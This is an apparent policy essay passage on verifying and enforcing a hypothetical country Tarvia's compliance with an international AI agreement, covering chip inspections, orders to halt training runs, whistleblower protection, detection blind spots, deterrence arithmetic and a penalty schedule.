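Before entry, Tarvia passes if inspectors get into a site of their choice within 48 hours and all 200 randomly sampled chips run the program. If 1% of the chips at a large site were dummies, the sample would include at least one dummy about 87% of the time.

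The last sentence of the clause matters most for a state with Tarvia's secrecy law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that a treaty can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so members need not prove what the state was hiding. In return, inspectors should learn as little else as possible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors can similarly count working chips without seeing the model that runs on them.

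#### Stopping a training run

> Tarvia shall establish effective mechanisms to suspend dangerous AI development.

A committee would satisfy this requirement even if the developer's chairman sat on it, it could only recommend a suspension, and it never met.

> The Director of the AI Safety Office may order any developer, including one owned by the state, to stop a training run. The developer must stop within six hours, even if it appeals. No minister may cancel the order for 14 days.

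To test this clause, the Director orders a halt to a large run in progress on a day that members choose without telling the developer. Tarvia passes if power and network records show that the run stopped within six hours. Developers save their progress regularly, so the halt should waste little work, and members can compensate the developer for the lost time with rented computing power.

The drill shows that an order to stop a run reaches the machines. But a Director who stops a harmless run for a test may still hesitate to stop a real one when the president wants the model finished.

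#### Staff who report breaches

> Tarvia shall protect persons who raise safety concerns in good faith.

Tarvia could protect engineers who complain to the developer's own compliance department but keep it a crime to share the same complaint with a foreigner. It could also arrest someone who contacted the secretariat and charge them with an unrelated crime such as tax evasion.

> Any worker may report a suspected breach to the secretariat in private, and doing so is not an offence under any law. If Tarvia dismisses, arrests or charges a worker within two years of a report, it must satisfy an independent panel that it would have done so anyway.

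Twice a year, inspectors pick 20 names at random from the payroll of the developer and its data centres, and interview each person alone. They ask whether the person knows how to reach the secretariat, and a year later they check what happened to all 20. Random selection gives some protection to anyone who speaks up, because the government can't tell which of the 20 did. The secretariat raises a case with the panel only if the worker agrees, because this reveals who made the report.

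Protection alone may not persuade whistleblowers to take the risk. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million. Tarvia's terms offer a reward and resettlement abroad, but only after inspectors confirm the report, to discourage people from inventing violations.

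### Evidence and its blind spots

Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways to catch a state that hides AI work. Five need little or no help from that state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting, depend on features in the chips. They listed a way to evade each method and concluded that no single one is foolproof.

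The later paper *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for readiness, which gives a better idea of what members could use in Tarvia now. Site inspections, cloud providers' records and rough power monitoring are usable today. Meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began the day Tarvia applied, its probation would end years before members could rely on these mechanisms.

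| Evidence | What members could do now | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Compare Tarvia's list of sites and chips with its purchases | Anything that Tarvia leaves off the list and bought unrecorded |
| Chip and computing records | Trace deliveries, read cloud providers' logs, check chips' locations | Forged papers, old chips and privately run data centres |
| Site visits | Count and run chips, at short notice | Hidden sites, and what happens between visits |
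| Audits | Check logs, security and training records | Doctored logs; the most demanding audits are not yet feasible |
| Model tests | Test a model for dangerous abilities | A different model that the developer did not hand over |
| Protected whistleblowing | Open a private line and interview staff | Secrets known only to a few loyal people |

Verifying chip location is the most promising addition. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and think governments could introduce it within about a year, though it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They give the same rating to the simpler idea of asking a customer to return a particular chip at short notice.

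Power records give limited evidence of what chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compared chips' electrical current with the work their operator had declared. Hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all got nearly the same score, so an alarm meant that the work did not match the declaration, but did not show what the work was. In Tarvia, such an alarm would justify a visit but never a penalty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder on a data centre's outside connections, which could make it harder to smuggle out the results of a secret run but would not directly prevent the run.

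Methods for proving how a developer trained a model are further from use. *SciCheck* (2026) tested one on models with up to about 500,000 parameters, while frontier models have many billions. Members can at least check that the model in use is the one the outside tester evaluated. The tester would record a digital fingerprint of the model file, and at their next visit inspectors would compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use.

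The largest blind spot is a data centre that Tarvia never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one system for spotting data centres from satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts supplies about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would take about 29 days to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's heaviest duties begin. A thousand chips would take almost ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state working hard at concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

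Members would therefore depend heavily on insiders who might disclose violations. Baker and colleagues similarly expect states to be able to circumvent the technical methods until research advances, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. Nobody knows how well these would work in a country like Tarvia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic that verification is feasible soon, but says it requires some participation by the monitored country.

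### When a breach pays

Detection deters a government only if something happens afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they do not specify a response, and Wasil and colleagues leave the question to future work. A breach is unattractive when

chance of detection × chance that members act × penalty > gain

Suppose Tarvia would gain 10 from a secret training run, and the penalty is the loss of all its benefits, worth 30.

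| Chance of detection | Chance that members act | Penalty | Expected penalty | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 30 | 18 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 9 | 10 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 | 7.2 | 10 | No |
| 0.6 | 1 | 30 | 18 | 20 | No |

With a detection probability of 0.6, members have to punish at least 56% of the violations they detect to deter cheating. In the third row, they double the penalty, but it is so harsh that they rarely impose it, so deterrence gets worse. In the fourth row, a race has raised the value of cheating so much that even punishing every detected violation doesn't deter it.

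Members can only penalize a state by taking away benefits they still control. At provisional entry Tarvia's benefits are worth 6, and if it doubts that the rest will arrive, the expected penalty is at most 3.6. A believable promise of later benefits is therefore part of the deterrent. Supplying chips and computing time year by year also helps, since members cannot easily recover a million chips they have already delivered.

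The voting rule largely determines the chance that members act. Suppose there are nine other members, each with a 90% chance of voting to punish Tarvia, independently of the rest. If they need consensus, they act only 39% of the time, and the expected penalty falls to 7. If the penalty applies unless six of the nine vote against it, it almost always applies. Real votes are not independent, because allies protect each other, as Hungary and Poland did in the EU. The nuclear suppliers use the weaker rule, consensus. When India's exemption was new, a Pacific Forum commentary noted that if India tested a weapon, the suppliers would meet and take a "consensus decision" on whether to end cooperation.

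Acting quickly can make up for some of the members' hesitation to act. The calculation so far assumes that Tarvia keeps its gain even when members punish it. If they can stop the run before it finishes, Tarvia also loses the gain. When members detect the run with probability 0.6 and act on half of detections, Tarvia keeps the gain in 70% of cases, for an expected gain of 7. It still faces an expected penalty of 9, so it is now better off complying.

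### Decisions, penalties and appeals

Tarvia's terms separate fact-finding from political decisions. Inspectors report what they found within seven days. A panel of five technical experts, chosen by lot from a standing list and excluding Tarvia's nationals, then has 21 days to decide whether there was a breach. If it finds one, the penalty in the schedule below applies automatically unless two-thirds of the other members vote to stop it within 14 days. As in the certification scheme described earlier, members write the cut-offs into their own export laws before Tarvia joins.

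| Breach (illustrative schedule) | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete report | 14 days to correct it | Members publish the fault and delay the next benefit |
| Refusing or obstructing a visit | Half of the rented computing power stops | All of it stops, and so do chip deliveries |
| Hiding chips | Inspectors seal them, and the next delivery shrinks by twice the number hidden | Deliveries stop |
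| Punishing someone who made a report | Deliveries stop until Tarvia frees or reinstates the person | Tarvia loses its vote |
| Hidden training run above the threshold | The run halts, and deliveries and rented computing power stop | Tarvia loses its vote and nearly all its benefits |

Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest a weaker response to small-scale chip smuggling than to an unauthorised training run. Without small penalties, members would have to choose between ignoring a late report and starting a diplomatic crisis over it, and they would usually ignore it.

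The ordinary procedure takes up to 42 days, longer than the 29 days that a hidden site might need. The head of the secretariat can therefore order an immediate halt and suspend rented computing power if there is evidence that a run could cause serious harm abroad. Three panel members review the order within 72 hours, and it lapses after 14 days unless they renew it while the full panel finishes its work. If the danger comes from a training method rather than from anything Tarvia did wrong, the halt covers every member that uses the method, so that a rival's developer can't gain two weeks from a false alarm.

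Tarvia can appeal to a separate tribunal, which has 60 days to decide. Penalties stay in force during the appeal so that a state can't appeal just to delay them. If Tarvia wins, members return the chips and computing time it lost, plus a quarter more. This discourages careless accusations, but it would hardly compensate a developer that had lost its lead.

### Keeping inspectors in the country

Expulsion as a last step may end inspections just when members are most worried. Iran was not expelled, but its case shows what the loss of access can mean. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties, and Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites, as Alvira recounts in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. Iran still let inspectors into undamaged facilities, but by March 2026 the IAEA (2026) had gone more than eight months without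 access to the enriched uranium Iran had declared. In June it could not say what the stockpile's size or location was, Dawn reported.

Tarvia's terms therefore allow suspension but not expulsion. Under suspension, Tarvia loses most of its benefits but must still accept inspections. A government that has lost all its benefits has little reason to admit inspectors, so Tarvia keeps benefits worth 3 (safety warnings, spare parts and a small amount of rented computing power) as long as it lets them in. This lowers the heaviest penalty from 30 to 27. If the probability of detection is 0.6 and a detected violation is always penalised, the expected penalty is 16.2, still well above a gain of 10.

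Tarvia must give twelve months' notice to leave. Chip deliveries stop when it gives notice, but inspections continue throughout the notice period, and leaving does not end a case that is already open. Chips supplied under the agreement remain subject to inspection for as long as they work. India accepted a similar rule, under which it cannot withdraw a nuclear facility from safeguards after designating it. A government could still break the agreement and refuse to admit inspectors, and members would then have to rely on satellites, customs records and people willing to talk.

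### The founders' own duties

Tarvia's negotiators would probably begin by asking whether American and Chinese laboratories face the same inspections. If the founders exempt themselves, Tarvia can fairly say that the agreement protects their lead in the name of safety. Inspecting Tarvia alone would also cover only a twentieth of the world's frontier computing power, even if Tarvia complied perfectly.

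Nuclear safeguards have had this problem for decades. The five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises choose which of their facilities to open to the IAEA. Carlson reports that the United States and Britain make all their civil facilities eligible for inspection, while China and Russia list only some, and that the agency lacks the money to inspect more than a few of them. India promised in 2005 to take on the same responsibilities as countries like the United States, and Carlson complains that it accepted less. But because those countries' own commitments are voluntary, a state asked to match them can easily argue for offering little.

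The founders should therefore accept the same core duties as Tarvia, in the same words, and go through the same reviews at 6, 12 and 24 months after the agreement takes effect. They would also have to change laws that stop foreign inspectors from entering sensitive sites. Their reviews should come first, so that Tarvia's parliament can read the results before it votes.

Even if Tarvia and the founders accept the same duties, they would not face equal penalties for breaking them. Cutting off chips would hurt Tarvia badly but would do little to a founder that makes its own. The strongest threat against such a founder may be that the others will restart the work they had agreed to stop, making everyone less safe. Founders could reduce the problem by keeping some of their largest training runs in data centres on one another's territory, where the host could cut the power. No government has offered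 to do this, and Tarvia would be right to ask what would happen if a founder cheated.
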